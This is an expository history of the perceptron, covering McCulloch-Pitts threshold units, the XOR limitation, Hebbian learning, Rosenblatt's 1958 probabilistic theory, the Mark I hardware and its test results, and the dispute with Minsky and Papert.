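# Rosenblatt's perceptron and the limits that Minsky and Papert proved

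## Threshold units and what one of them can compute

The perceptron is a machine that learns from examples to sort patterns into two classes. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, proposed it in 1957, and his group then built one. A later proof showed that it would learn any classification its wiring could represent. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved theorems about what the wiring could not represent. For more than a decade afterwards, few people in artificial intelligence worked on neural networks, which are machines built from many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the mid-1980s researchers learned to train networks with more layers. Interest then revived, and by 1988 the old argument had resumed.

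People still argue about whether Minsky and Papert's book made neural networks unpopular, because the order of events suggests that it did. Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons* gives the usual account, that the book turned people away from neural networks for a time by exposing flaws in Rosenblatt's design, chiefly its failure on one small logic problem. *The Perceptron* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Science's magazine IISc Connect, blames scientific rivalry for much of the half-century that AI took to flourish. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) retold the story as a mock fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. He admitted to "some hostility" behind the work, but held that the book had demonstrated much less than its readers took from it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants, and his *Historical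 Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) argued that the book came to be read as a death sentence because of how the controversy ended, and that this reading did not cause the ending. Judging between these versions requires knowing what the theorems cover. They concern machines whose final decision is made by a single component, the threshold unit.

### The unit of 1943

The threshold unit goes back to Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist at the University of Illinois, and Walter Pitts, a young logician. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not. A cell's firing is therefore like a statement that is either true or false, and a net of cells is like a logical expression.

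They made five assumptions:

- A cell fires completely or not at all.
- It fires only if impulses reach some fixed number of its synapses (the contacts through which one cell acts on another) at nearly the same moment.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse stops the cell from firing at that moment.
- The structure of the net never changes.

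With threshold units, McCulloch and Pitts could build a cell that fires for "A or B", one for "A and B" and one for "A and not B", and chain them together. Their worked example was an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for an instant, but cold if it stays there. In their net, the "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor was active on two successive time steps. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor has just been active, or if the cold receptor was active and then fell silent a step later. Two intermediate cells are enough to connect the receptors to these cells. They also proved that some net fits any logical description of this kind, provided the description never requires a cell to fire when nothing has excited it.

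Physiologists did not know whether inhibition prevents a cell from firing outright or merely raises its threshold. McCulloch and Pitts also proved that for any net with one kind of inhibition, there is a net with the other kind that has the same behaviour, though it may be slower. Raising the threshold by one has the same effect as subtracting one from the total excitation, so inhibition can enter the sum as a negative number.

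In its general form, a threshold unit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, which may be positive or negative, and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x and y and weights α and β, the output is 1 exactly when αx + βy > θ.

Set both weights to 1. The sum is then just the number of inputs that are on, and the threshold alone decides which logical rule the unit computes:

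| x | y | x + y | OR: θ = 0.5 | AND: θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For "x and not y", weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5 will do. (Many courses let the unit fire when the sum equals the threshold as well as when it exceeds it, which is why Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture Notes* give OR a threshold of 1 and AND a threshold of 2. Nothing of substance depends on the choice.)

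### A straight line through a square

If x is plotted on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the four possible inputs, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), are the corners of a square. The points where αx + βy equals θ form a straight line. The unit outputs 1 for inputs on one side of the line and 0 for inputs on the other side or on the line itself. Changing the weights tilts the line, and changing the threshold slides it.

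For OR, a slanted line separates the bottom left corner from the other three. For AND, a parallel line further up separates the top right corner from the rest. Two classes of inputs are linearly separable if some threshold unit can distinguish them. With two inputs, this means that a straight line can run between the classes. With three inputs, the square becomes a cube and the line becomes a flat plane. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ corners, and the algebra is the same.

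A single threshold unit can compute all but two of the 16 possible rules for two binary inputs. Each rule chooses which corners of a square get a 1. A line can separate any single corner, or any two neighbouring corners, from the rest, and swapping the two sides gives the rules that pick three corners. The rules that pick all four corners or none are trivial. The two rules that one unit cannot compute pick a pair of diagonally opposite corners.

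### Exclusive or

One of those two is exclusive or, usually written XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of the inputs is on. It is 1 at the bottom right and top left corners and 0 at the other two. Suppose some threshold unit computes it, with weights α and β and threshold θ. Each corner then imposes a condition on α, β and θ.

- For x = 0, y = 0 the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For x = 1, y = 0 the output must be 1, so α > θ.
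- For x = 0, y = 1 the output must be 1, so β > θ.
- For x = 1, y = 1 the output must be 0, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives α + β > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore α + β > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights and threshold exist.

The square shows the same contradiction. If a line separated the corners marked 1 from the corners marked 0, the midpoint of each pair would lie on the same side as that pair. But both pairs have the same midpoint, where the square's diagonals cross, so that point would have to lie on both sides of the line.

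The proof rules out every choice of weights, so no training procedure could make one unit compute XOR from x and y alone.

The proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR is also a very small result, and Minsky and Papert treated it as one. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they wrote out the four conditions for the opposite rule, which outputs 1 when the inputs agree, and called the example "almost trivial". They used it as a warm-up, noting that arguments of this sort are hard to extend to many inputs. They then turned to a method based on symmetry that does extend, and reached the question of whether the number of lit points in a whole picture is odd. XOR is the two-point case of that question.

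### Getting past the limit, and the meaning of "single-layer"

Three threshold units can compute XOR, though a single one cannot. XOR means "x and not y, or y and not x", so one unit computes "x and not y", a second computes "y and not x", and a third takes the OR of their outputs. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model already included all of these components.

Another way to compute XOR, which matters more for the perceptron, keeps x and y as inputs to the final unit and adds a helper unit z that outputs 1 only when both are on. The final unit has weights of 1 for x, 1 for y and −2 for z, with a threshold of 0.5. The sums at the four corners are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as XOR requires. In the picture, z adds a third dimension and lifts the top right corner of the square off the page, so a flat plane can separate the two classes.

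Learning, in this field, means changing weights, and some of a network's weights can be fixed in advance. In Rosenblatt's design, fixed units stood between the light detectors and the output units, and training changed only the weights on the connections into the output units. A single-layer perceptron has one layer of adjustable weights, even if fixed units stand in front of it. A multilayer network has two or more layers of adjustable weights. The three-unit net for XOR counts as single-layer if its first two units are fixed and training adjusts only the three weights on the final unit. It counts as multilayer if training changes the weights of the first two units too.

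Layers are now counted differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. People usually count every layer of weights, since training a modern network normally adjusts all of them, but some count the layers of units instead. Rosenblatt's machine has two layers by the first count and three by the second. In 1988 Papert called the machines in the book "one-layer perceptrons", following the older way of counting.

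The popular claim that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR is therefore true if the adjustable unit receives only x and y, but false if one of the fixed units in front of it takes input from both points, as z does. Adding such a unit is easy with two points. With a picture of hundreds of points, the difficulty is how many points each fixed unit would have to take in at once, and most of Minsky and Papert's theorems are about that.

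### Learning as a change in connections

None of this explains where the weights come from. McCulloch and Pitts assumed a net that never changes, but they did consider learning. They imagined a nerve ending that at first cannot excite the next cell, and can do so only after both have been active at the same moment. They then showed that a fixed net with a loop in it, where activity can circulate indefinitely, behaves in the same way. This was enough for their purpose, because the logic stayed the same. They added that the equivalence was formal and did not explain what happens in a brain.

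The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb based a theory of learning on changes in the connections between brain cells. When he wrote *The Organization of Behavior* (Hebb, 1949), psychologists had two pictures of the cortex. In the switchboard picture, learning is the acquisition of connections between cells. Field theorists denied that learning depends on connections and treated the cortex as a uniform medium in which only the pattern of excitation matters. Hebb defended connections and proposed a mechanism. In the sentence that Olazaran and most later writers quote, he supposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell more effective at firing the second. In a threshold unit, this corresponds to an increase in the weight.

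Hebb concluded from this that cells excited together by a sight would come to excite one another, forming a "cell-assembly" that could stay active for perhaps half a second or a second, long enough to be the physical side of a single perception. The obvious objection was that such connections were unlikely to exist exactly where the theory needed them. Hebb answered that among enough randomly connected cells, even improbable arrangements occur often. Rosenblatt also relied on random wiring.

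Hebb had little direct evidence, and said that as neurophysiology these chapters went "beyond the bounds of useful speculation". He saw promise in the mathematical work of McCulloch, Pitts and others, but thought it had so far simplified the psychological problem "almost out of existence". His own rule strengthens a connection when two cells are active together, whether or not the response was right. Nothing in the rule itself corrects a mistake, which matters for building machines.

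Two years later Minsky, then a graduate student, tried a version with reward. In the summer of 1951 he and Dean Edmonds built a learning machine at Harvard with a couple of thousand dollars from the Office of Naval Research. By Minsky's account it had about three hundred vacuum tubes and stored what it had learned in the positions of forty control knobs, which it turned with electric clutches. Much of the wiring was random, and signals spread through it by chance. After each response the operator rewarded or punished the machine, which strengthened or weakened the connections that had just carried a signal. "I guess you could call it a machine with Hebb's synapses," Minsky told Olazaran. It learned some things but failed at others, such as recognising the same thing in different positions, which Minsky thought would take far too many neurons. The machine was one of the first neural networks.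 Minsky, who later became their best-known critic, gave up on the approach because of the size it required, well before Rosenblatt began.

From 1956 Minsky worked on symbolic AI, an approach to building intelligence with programs that manipulate symbols by rules, for example to prove a theorem or plan a chess move. Symbolic AI researchers modeled thought on the digital computer, while Rosenblatt and the other neural network builders modeled their machines on the brain. Through the 1960s the two groups competed over both how to build an intelligent machine and who should get funding.

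## Rosenblatt's 1958 theory of a learning brain

Rosenblatt came to the perceptron by looking for a model of how the brain stores memories. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, recalled starting from the psychologist Karl Lashley's findings, which suggested that the cortex spreads each memory over a wide area and that one part of it can stand in for another. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he already proposed in his first report on the subject, in January 1957, that the model would work by probabilities and get its reliability from large numbers of elements. The journal *Psychological Review* published the theory in November 1958 in Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron*.

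### Stored images or changed connections

Rosenblatt began by asking how an organism senses the world, in what form it remembers what it has sensed, and how those memories affect what it recognises and does. Physiologists had made real progress only on the first question, so he took up the other two.

One school held that the brain stores a coded copy of what it has seen. Anyone who knew the code could in principle reconstruct the original scene from the copy. To recognise something, the brain would have to compare it with its stored copies. The other school, which included Hebb, thought the brain didn't need copies. In their view, experience changes the connections between cells, and all that remains of a sight is a tendency to respond to it in a certain way. Signals from a new sight pass through the altered connections and trigger the appropriate response directly, with no search. Rosenblatt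 called this the "connectionist" position and adopted it. He used "response" to mean any distinguishable state of the organism, including activity in a group of brain cells that has no outward sign.

### Random wiring as a principle

Theorists had designed nets like McCulloch and Pitts's to perform particular recognition tasks. Rosenblatt thought that refining these designs would never explain a biological brain, because they needed precise connections and often too many cells, and in some of them one misplaced connection would stop the whole net working. Since anatomists knew only the general layout of the brain, he wanted to use probability theory instead of symbolic logic, which suits a net whose every connection is known.

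Rosenblatt took his assumptions mainly from Hebb, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had written a book on perception, and from Ross Ashby and Albert Uttley, who built brain models. He assumed that the brain's important networks are largely random at birth, within a few genetic constraints, and differ between individuals. Activity changes the cells, so a stimulus may later excite different cells than it did at first. With enough experience, similar stimuli come to excite the same cells and dissimilar stimuli different ones. Reward and punishment may help or hinder these changes. In his theory, similarity depends on how the perceiving system is built and what it has experienced, so geometrically similar figures need not be similar to a nervous system.

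In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt explained random wiring as a choice of method. Most theorists started with a function and designed one network to carry it out. He instead wrote rules that generate a whole class of networks, with the individual connections left to chance, and then worked out what the networks in the class have in common. A critic named Sutherland had argued against Hebb that if chance wiring differs between individuals, nobody can predict behaviour in detail from the wiring. Rosenblatt replied that physicists do something similar in statistical mechanics, where regular laws follow from the disorderly motion of many particles. But he granted that real brains must combine random with specific wiring, and left the proportions open. The people who built his machine later had doubts about random wiring too.

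### From the retina to a response

The simplest perceptron in the 1958 paper has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a retina, a grid of points that are each either on or off. Each association unit receives signals from a few points scattered at random over the grid, through x excitatory connections, which each add 1 when their point is on, and y inhibitory connections, which each subtract 1. The unit fires when the total reaches its fixed threshold θ.

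The association units send signals to the response units. Rosenblatt called the association units that feed a given response its source-set. In the version he analysed, each response unit also sends inhibitory signals back to all association units outside its own source-set, so that two responses cannot stay active together. A figure on the retina first activates some association units in every source-set, while all the responses are still inactive. The response with the strongest incoming signal then gets slightly ahead, shuts off the association units that feed the other responses, and becomes dominant. Rosenblatt considered measuring the strength of the signal by its sum or its mean over the active units, and usually found the mean better because it depends less on how many units are active in each set.

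In an untrained machine, chance decides which response wins. To let the machine learn, Rosenblatt gave each association unit a "value" that determines how strongly its signal counts. This value is the weight described in the previous section, except that in 1958 it belonged to the unit, so a unit that fed two responses had the same value for both. By 1962 he had moved the values to the individual connections.

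He also described a larger perceptron with a "projection area" between the retina and the association units. Each unit in this area draws its connections from points clustered around a centre and is sensitive to outlines. The simple version can compare figures only by the area they share, which he admitted was a disadvantage in many tests.

### How many units fire, and how many fire twice

The theory relies mostly on two probabilities. P_a is the expected share of association units that a figure activates. P_c is the probability that a unit that fires for one figure also fires for another.

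Suppose that a figure lights a fraction R of the retina. Each connection then has a chance R of coming from a lit point. If e excitatory and i inhibitory connections come from lit points, the unit fires when e − i is at least θ. The probability of each combination follows from the binomial formula, the one that gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a run of coin tosses:

P_a = Σ (x choose e) Rᵉ(1 − R)ˣ⁻ᵉ · (y choose i) Rⁱ(1 − R)ʸ⁻ⁱ, summed over all pairs with e − i ≥ θ.

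A unit with two excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of two fires only if both excitatory points are lit and the inhibitory point is dark. When half the retina is lit, the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, so P_a = 1/8.

The inhibitory connection also steadies the response to figures of different sizes. If the figure grows from half the retina to four fifths, P_a rises only from 0.125 to 0.128, whereas without the inhibitory connection it would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. Rosenblatt thought this important because a perceptron works well only when P_a stays near its best value.

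P_c depends on how much two figures overlap. Let L be the fraction of the first figure's points that the second leaves dark, and G the fraction of the remaining points that the second lights. In the example, a unit that fires for the first figure also fires for the second only if it loses neither excitatory signal and gains no inhibitory one, so P_c = (1 − L)²(1 − G). For two figures that each cover half the retina:

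| Share of the first figure's points also in the second | P_c |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.125 |
| 0% | 0 |

When two figures each cover half the retina and overlap by 50%, P_c equals P_a. Chance alone would produce that much overlap, so firing for one figure makes a unit no more likely to fire for the other. Above 50%, firing for one makes it more likely to fire for the other. More connections and a higher threshold make the units more selective. With ten excitatory connections, no inhibitory ones and a threshold of ten, P_c is about 0.35 at 90% overlap and about 0.001 at 50%. With lower thresholds, P_c can stay above zero even for figures that share no points, because a unit may have enough connections to each figure to fire for both.

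### Three ways to change a value

Rosenblatt compared three rules for how the values of association units change when a response is active. In the alpha system, each active unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it. In the beta system, every source-set gains the same fixed total. The set whose response has won divides this total among its active units, while the other sets spread theirs evenly across all their units. In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive units in the same source-set, so the set's total value stays constant.

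For example, suppose that each source-set has ten units, two units are active in the winning set, and the fixed total in the beta system is 1:

| Change in value | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each active unit, winning set | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Each inactive unit, winning set | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Each unit, other set | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Total, winning set | +2 | +1 | 0 |

The rules differ most when one class has more examples than another. In the alpha system, the source-set that the experimenter reinforces more often gains more value, which favours its response even when that response is wrong. The beta system avoids this imbalance but does even worse, because its values grow without limit and large values amplify small accidental differences between the sets. The gamma system avoids both problems, and by Rosenblatt's equations it learns as well from unequal numbers of examples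 as an alpha system that compares mean values does from equal numbers.

In all three systems, the experimenter forces the correct response during training, and the active units gain value whether or not the machine would have given that response unprompted. Rosenblatt also described "bivalent" systems, in which active units can lose value as well as gain it, so that an experimenter can reward or punish a response. These can learn by trial and error, but they too change their values after correct responses. The error-correction rule, for which he and his colleagues later proved the convergence theorem, changes values only when the response is wrong.

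### What the theory predicted

Rosenblatt worked out the chance of a correct response in two situations. In one, the experimenter trains the machine and then shows it the same figures again. In the other, the test figures are new members of the same classes, at random positions on the retina. A single equation gave a close approximation to both probabilities:

P = [1 − (1 − P_a)ᴺ] · φ(Z), where Z = (c₁n + c₂) / √(c₃n² + c₄n).

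Here n is the number of training figures for each response, and N is the number of units in each source-set that do not also feed the other response. The term in brackets is the chance that the test figure activates at least one of the N units for the correct response. When N is 100, this chance is practically 1 if P_a is 1/8, but only about 0.39 if P_a is 0.005. The function φ(Z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below Z, so φ(0) is one half. The four constants depend on the wiring, the learning rule and the kinds of figure. For new figures, c₂ is always zero.

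He first applied the equation to random patterns of dots with arbitrary labels. The experimenter might show 1,000 patterns and reinforce one response for the first 500 and the other for the rest. Patterns that share a label have nothing else in common, so c₁ is zero. The machine can memorise some of them, but as n grows, Z shrinks towards zero and the machine's accuracy falls to chance. Its accuracy on new patterns is never better than chance.

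With real classes, such as squares and circles, c₁ need not be zero. As n grows, Z approaches c₁/√c₃ for both old and new figures, so it stops mattering whether the machine has seen a particular square before. Performance at this limit is better than chance if two squares share more active units than expected from P_a, and a square and a circle share fewer. Rosenblatt said that most simple geometrical shapes could meet this condition if the designer chose x, y and θ properly.

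Rosenblatt (1958) published predictions from the theory in the laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*. With 100 association units in each source-set, and training on 100 squares and 100 circles, the predicted chance of a correct response was 0.92 for a figure from the training set and 0.85 for a new one. With unlimited training, both probabilities approach 0.887. Performance on old figures gets slightly worse with more training because the benefit of having seen any one figure fades as thousands of others change the same values.

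These figures are calculated, partly from estimates. Rosenblatt could not derive some of the variances in the 1958 paper, so he suggested setting each standard deviation to half the expected value, which he considered conservative. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed all the main predictions, but left the results for later publication. In his 1962 book he reserved the word "generalisation" for cases where the new figure shares no retinal points with the old ones, and said that simple perceptrons cannot generalise in this sense. The 0.85 figure depends on the training squares being spread widely enough for a new square to overlap some of them.

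A larger machine should do better, because the limit approaches 1 as the number of association units grows. Rosenblatt expected a few thousand of them to make errors negligible for squares and circles. The number of points on the retina soon stops mattering. Adding responses makes performance worse if they all exclude one another, but he saw that 100 classes differing in features such as dark or light and tall or short need only seven yes-or-no responses, since seven binary choices give 128 combinations. This saving disappears if the machine can recognise each pattern only as a whole. Because each association uses many cells, damage to part of the association system would slightly weaken all memories without wiping out any, which fits what Lashley had found.

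He also claimed that a perceptron could form classes without being told which answers are right. A machine left alone ends up giving the same response to everything if its values only grow. Rosenblatt reported that when each value decays at a rate proportional to its size, the machine instead settles into one response for each of two dissimilar classes. The magazine article extended this to "any arbitrary environment", a much bolder claim than the journal's.

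### Six parameters and an admitted limit

Rosenblatt's largest claim was that he could predict learning from six physical quantities: x, y, θ, the proportion of responses to which each association unit connects, and the numbers of association and response units. Earlier theorists had fitted curves to behaviour and refitted them for each new animal or task. Rosenblatt quoted a remark attributed to the chemist Kistiakowsky, "given seven parameters, I could fit an elephant". He replied that his own parameters could be measured independently of the behaviour, so a bad prediction would count against the theory.

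This was fair for the wiring, but value was a seventh, hypothetical quantity, and the predictions depended on the rule for updating it. The magazine article conceded that value had no clearly identifiable counterpart in the brain and that physiologists would find it extremely hard to detect. Without a measurement of value, a wrong prediction might mean only that the modeller had chosen the wrong rule.

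Rosenblatt said plainly that the perceptron generally could not learn tasks that depend on a relationship between two things, such as "name the object left of the square". It could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right, because each answer depends on a definite set of conditions. He compared it to the brain-damaged patients of the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who could deal with concrete things but not with abstractions, and said that relational tasks called for some system "more advanced in principle". In his 1962 book he added that a simple perceptron could learn a relation such as "the triangle is inside the circle" only by rote, with the trainer teaching it every case separately.

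## The 1958 announcement and the Mark I machine

The public heard about the perceptron in July 1958, four months before the journal article appeared. The Office of Naval Research, which had supported Rosenblatt's project for a year, held a demonstration for reporters. His machine had not been built yet, so an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau and had cost about $2 million, simulated a perceptron. It received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right side of a field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials.

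Guessing would have given about 50 correct answers, so the simulated perceptron had clearly learned something. But the task was about as easy as a perceptron can be given. Squares on the left and squares on the right light different points, so they excite largely different association units, and training on one side has little effect on responses to the other. Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that the ideal situation for a simple perceptron is two classes of figures clustered in different parts of the retina.

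A single threshold unit with no association units in front of it could do the same job. If every point in the left half has a weight of 1, every point in the right half has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 0, the unit outputs 1 for anything on the left and 0 for anything on the right, whatever its shape. So the demonstration did not test whether a perceptron could recognise a shape. Because it ran on a digital computer, it also did not show whether anyone could build the machine at a reasonable cost.

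### What Rosenblatt said and what the newspapers wrote

On 8 July the *New York Times* ran the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". It reported that the Navy expected the computer to "walk, talk, see, write", reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A second headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", followed on 13 July. The Mark I, the machine with 400 light sensors, had not yet been built, although Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* takes the second headline as a description of it.

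In his own article that summer in the laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt wrote that the world was about to see a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He thought a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. Later versions might translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers, help to land aircraft, or explore space as a "robot passenger". But he cautioned that such speculation "cannot really be evaluated at this time", that practical applications would not come soon, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

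The article did not mention machines that reproduce or are conscious. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes that idea to Rosenblatt, who it says thought this possible for brains built on an assembly line. He was more restrained in a 1958 interview, part of which punctum books has reprinted. Asked what the perceptron could not do, he answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." Reporters presented distant possibilities as things the Navy expected, but many of those possibilities came from Rosenblatt.

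In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt blamed the press for part of the hostility his work had met. He wrote that newspapers had covered the story with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and gave as an example a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma: "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He accepted some blame himself, because his first reports had lacked mathematical rigour. But he thought the most important cause was probably that critics misunderstood his purpose. They judged the perceptron as an invention for recognising patterns, when he had meant it first as a model of the brain. He also complained that popularisers capitalised "perceptron", as if it were the name of one machine.

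This defence is only partly convincing. The laboratory had introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a machine that "responds like the human mind", and the applications Rosenblatt listed in the same article were inventions. The publicity also angered researchers competing for the same money.

### The hardware

The laboratory showed the finished machine to the public in June 1960. Charles Wightman and Francis Martin had done most of the engineering, and John Hay ran the experiments. This time Rosenblatt was modest. According to the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1960), he said that the Mark I could perform only the simplest recognition tasks and was interesting for its principles, not its performance.

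The Mark I received images through a modified view camera with 400 photoresistors, in a 20 by 20 grid, where the film would normally go. A photoresistor is a component whose electrical resistance changes with the light falling on it. Each one controlled a relay, an electrically operated switch. With enough light, the relay closed and sent out signals of +24 and −24 volts, so each point in the image was either on or off. A panel of 400 neon lamps let the operator check what the machine was receiving.

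These signals went to 512 association units through a large patch panel, where the operator plugged in each connection by hand. The experimenter chose the number of excitatory and inhibitory connections per association unit, and to keep the wiring random, a program on an IBM 704 picked the points to connect (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960, *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*). The program printed each unit's connections on a separate page.

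Each association unit added up its incoming voltages and closed its relay if the total exceeded a threshold that all the units shared. For a threshold of two, the operator set 32 volts. A unit with two more excitatory than inhibitory signals received 48 volts and fired, while a unit with only one more received 24 volts and did not. The setting was 8 volts above the exact boundary of 24 to allow for small differences between the units.

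The Mark I stored each association unit's weight in a potentiometer, a variable resistor like the volume knob on a radio, which was turned by a small electric motor. The knob's position set the unit's output anywhere between −11 and +11 volts, and this voltage was the weight. At full power, the motor turned the shaft about one sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

A second plugboard determined which association units fed each of the eight response units. Each response unit added up the voltages of its active association units and switched on if the sum was more than a few thousandths of a volt above zero. Eight on-or-off responses give 256 combinations, although the laboratory said that using them all would take many more association units.

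### One training step

Suppose the operator is teaching the machine the letter X, for which the first response unit should be on, but that unit is off.

1. The operator holds a white X on a black background in front of the camera. Some of the photoresistors close their relays, and some of the association units fire.
2. The operator presses a button that connects the association units to the response units. The voltages of the active units add up to less than the threshold, so the first response lamp shows 0.
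3. The operator sees the error and moves that response unit's switch to the left, which closes the correction circuit.
4. The response unit sends a voltage back to the motors of the active association units connected to it. Because the wrong answer was 0, the motors turn the knobs towards positive voltages. Had the wrong answer been 1, they would have turned the other way. The knobs of inactive units stay where they are.
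5. Every few seconds the operator disconnects the response units and reconnects them to see whether the answer has changed. Once the lamp shows 1, the operator returns the switch to the middle and goes on to the next letter.

If the answer was right the first time, the operator changed nothing. The motors were slow, but they did not have to turn far, because dozens of knobs moved together and the response unit reacted to a change of a few millivolts in the sum of their voltages. When the answer was checked less often, the motors kept running after it was right, and the correction overshot.

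Hay and colleagues also described ways to train without an operator at the switches. When the experimenter forced every response, a projector could show up to 80 slides in sequence. A hole punched near the edge of each slide let a spot of light fall on the top row of the retina, which set the response units to the correct answer. The hardware also had "zeroing" units that kept the sum of the weights feeding each response at zero, as in Rosenblatt's gamma system. Erasing an old memory took about 20 minutes, because the motors first drove every weight to a negative voltage and then let it drift back.

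### Letters

At the 1960 demonstration, the Mark I identified all 26 letters of the alphabet without error after 40 exposures to each. This was the machine's best-known result, and Rosenblatt's 1962 book gives the conditions. The letters always appeared in the same position. Five response units represented the alphabet, with a different on-off pattern for each letter, and the experimenters had chosen the patterns partly to make the task easier. Rosenblatt called the task "about the limit of the capacity" of the machine. Mixing in a second typeface reduced accuracy to 79% in the 1960 figures and 85% at best in the book. On a task this hard, the machine was likely to misidentify a letter that had been moved from its learned position.

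In a simpler task, the machine learned to distinguish E from X at various positions, even when the trainer deliberately made mistakes 30% of the time. Training took somewhat longer than usual, but the machine eventually made no errors. This makes sense because its memory added up many small changes, and the trainer was still right more than twice as often as wrong. Random dots around the letters lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance.

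Simulations could use more association units than the hardware. In results Rosenblatt published in March 1960, a simulated perceptron with 1,000 association units learned to separate X from E without error after 20 training pictures, with the letters tilted by up to 30 degrees. When the letters could appear at any angle, it got about 90% right after 60 pictures. E and F, which differ by a single stroke, were harder to separate, and accuracy was a little over 80% after 60 pictures even with no rotation.

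Further simulations in the 1962 book tested the perceptron's design. In one, ten perceptrons learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. All ten were perfect within 300 training pictures when each correction went in the right direction, but only two were perfect after 2,000 when the directions were random. Another simulation restricted each association unit's connections to a neighbourhood of the retina, which is closer to how real eyes are wired. The best restricted wiring never differed from fully random wiring by more than one percentage point for squares and triangles, and it helped slightly for bars. Random wiring did little harm on large, simple figures, but Rosenblatt had not tried units designed to detect particular shapes.

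### Shapes, ships and clutter

The most detailed tests of the hardware came from an attempt to find objects in aerial photographs. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, Murray (1961) trained the Mark I to respond to one target, then showed it that target and other figures, all upright but in varying positions.

| Target | Other figures | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
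| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship against clutter | Clutter alone | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft in a protective bay | Aircraft alone, empty bay, sheds and trenches | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The detection rates were high, but the last column shows false alarms. The machine trained on the letter X also responded to every E and every O. Training with targets alone raises the weights of the units that respond to the target, and most other figures activate some of the same units. The remedy was to train on some of the other figures too, with the opposite response. After this training, and with four looks at each figure in different positions, the machine trained on the cross detected all six targets and gave no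 false alarms in 30 trials.

When two figures appeared together, this remedy also reduced detections. For the machine trained on the circle, false alarms fell from 43% to 10% and detections from 91% to 50%. Murray expected more rounds of training to recover much of the loss, since these tests had used only one round.

The images of ships and aircraft were also simplified. The retina was so coarse that a real photograph would have become a scatter of black spots, so the experimenters traced the objects and filled in the outlines. The machine's inputs were clean silhouettes, with artificial clutter added in the ship test. Murray also trained it on a regular grid of dots that resembled a field of storage tanks. It recognised the grid in all 20 trials at the original size, but in only 40% when the image shrank to six tenths of that size, and in 20% against a heavy background of lines.

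Rosenblatt had also expected a perceptron to tolerate damaged parts, because many units share each memory. Hay and colleagues were similarly unconcerned about wiring mistakes. They advised operators to use the next point's socket if all the sockets for a point were full, reasoning that random errors would not bias the machine. This was a sensible expectation, but they did not measure how accuracy changed as units failed or wires were misplaced.

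### Why the machine could not simply grow

Rosenblatt's equations implied that a larger machine would be more accurate, but the Mark I had only 512 association units to divide among its responses, or about 100 each with five responses.

Adding association units to the Mark I was expensive because each one needed its own amplifier, relay, potentiometers and motor. Each unit had only one weight, which saved parts, although the theory by then used a separate weight for every connection to a response unit. With 512 association units and eight response units, the machine would have needed 4,096 motor-driven weights to match the theory.

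The patch panel also limited the number of connections. Each of the 400 points had 20 excitatory and 20 inhibitory sockets, which allowed 8,000 connections of each kind, or at most 15 of each kind for each of the 512 association units. Doubling the number of units would have cut that maximum to seven, although Rosenblatt had found that distinguishing similar patterns tends to require more connections per unit. Wiring all 512 units to the maximum meant plugging in 15,360 connections by hand. Hay and colleagues warned that rewiring was costly and slow and that it wore out the sockets, which could eventually snap off. Experimenters therefore could not easily try many random wirings, even though the theory described their average behaviour.

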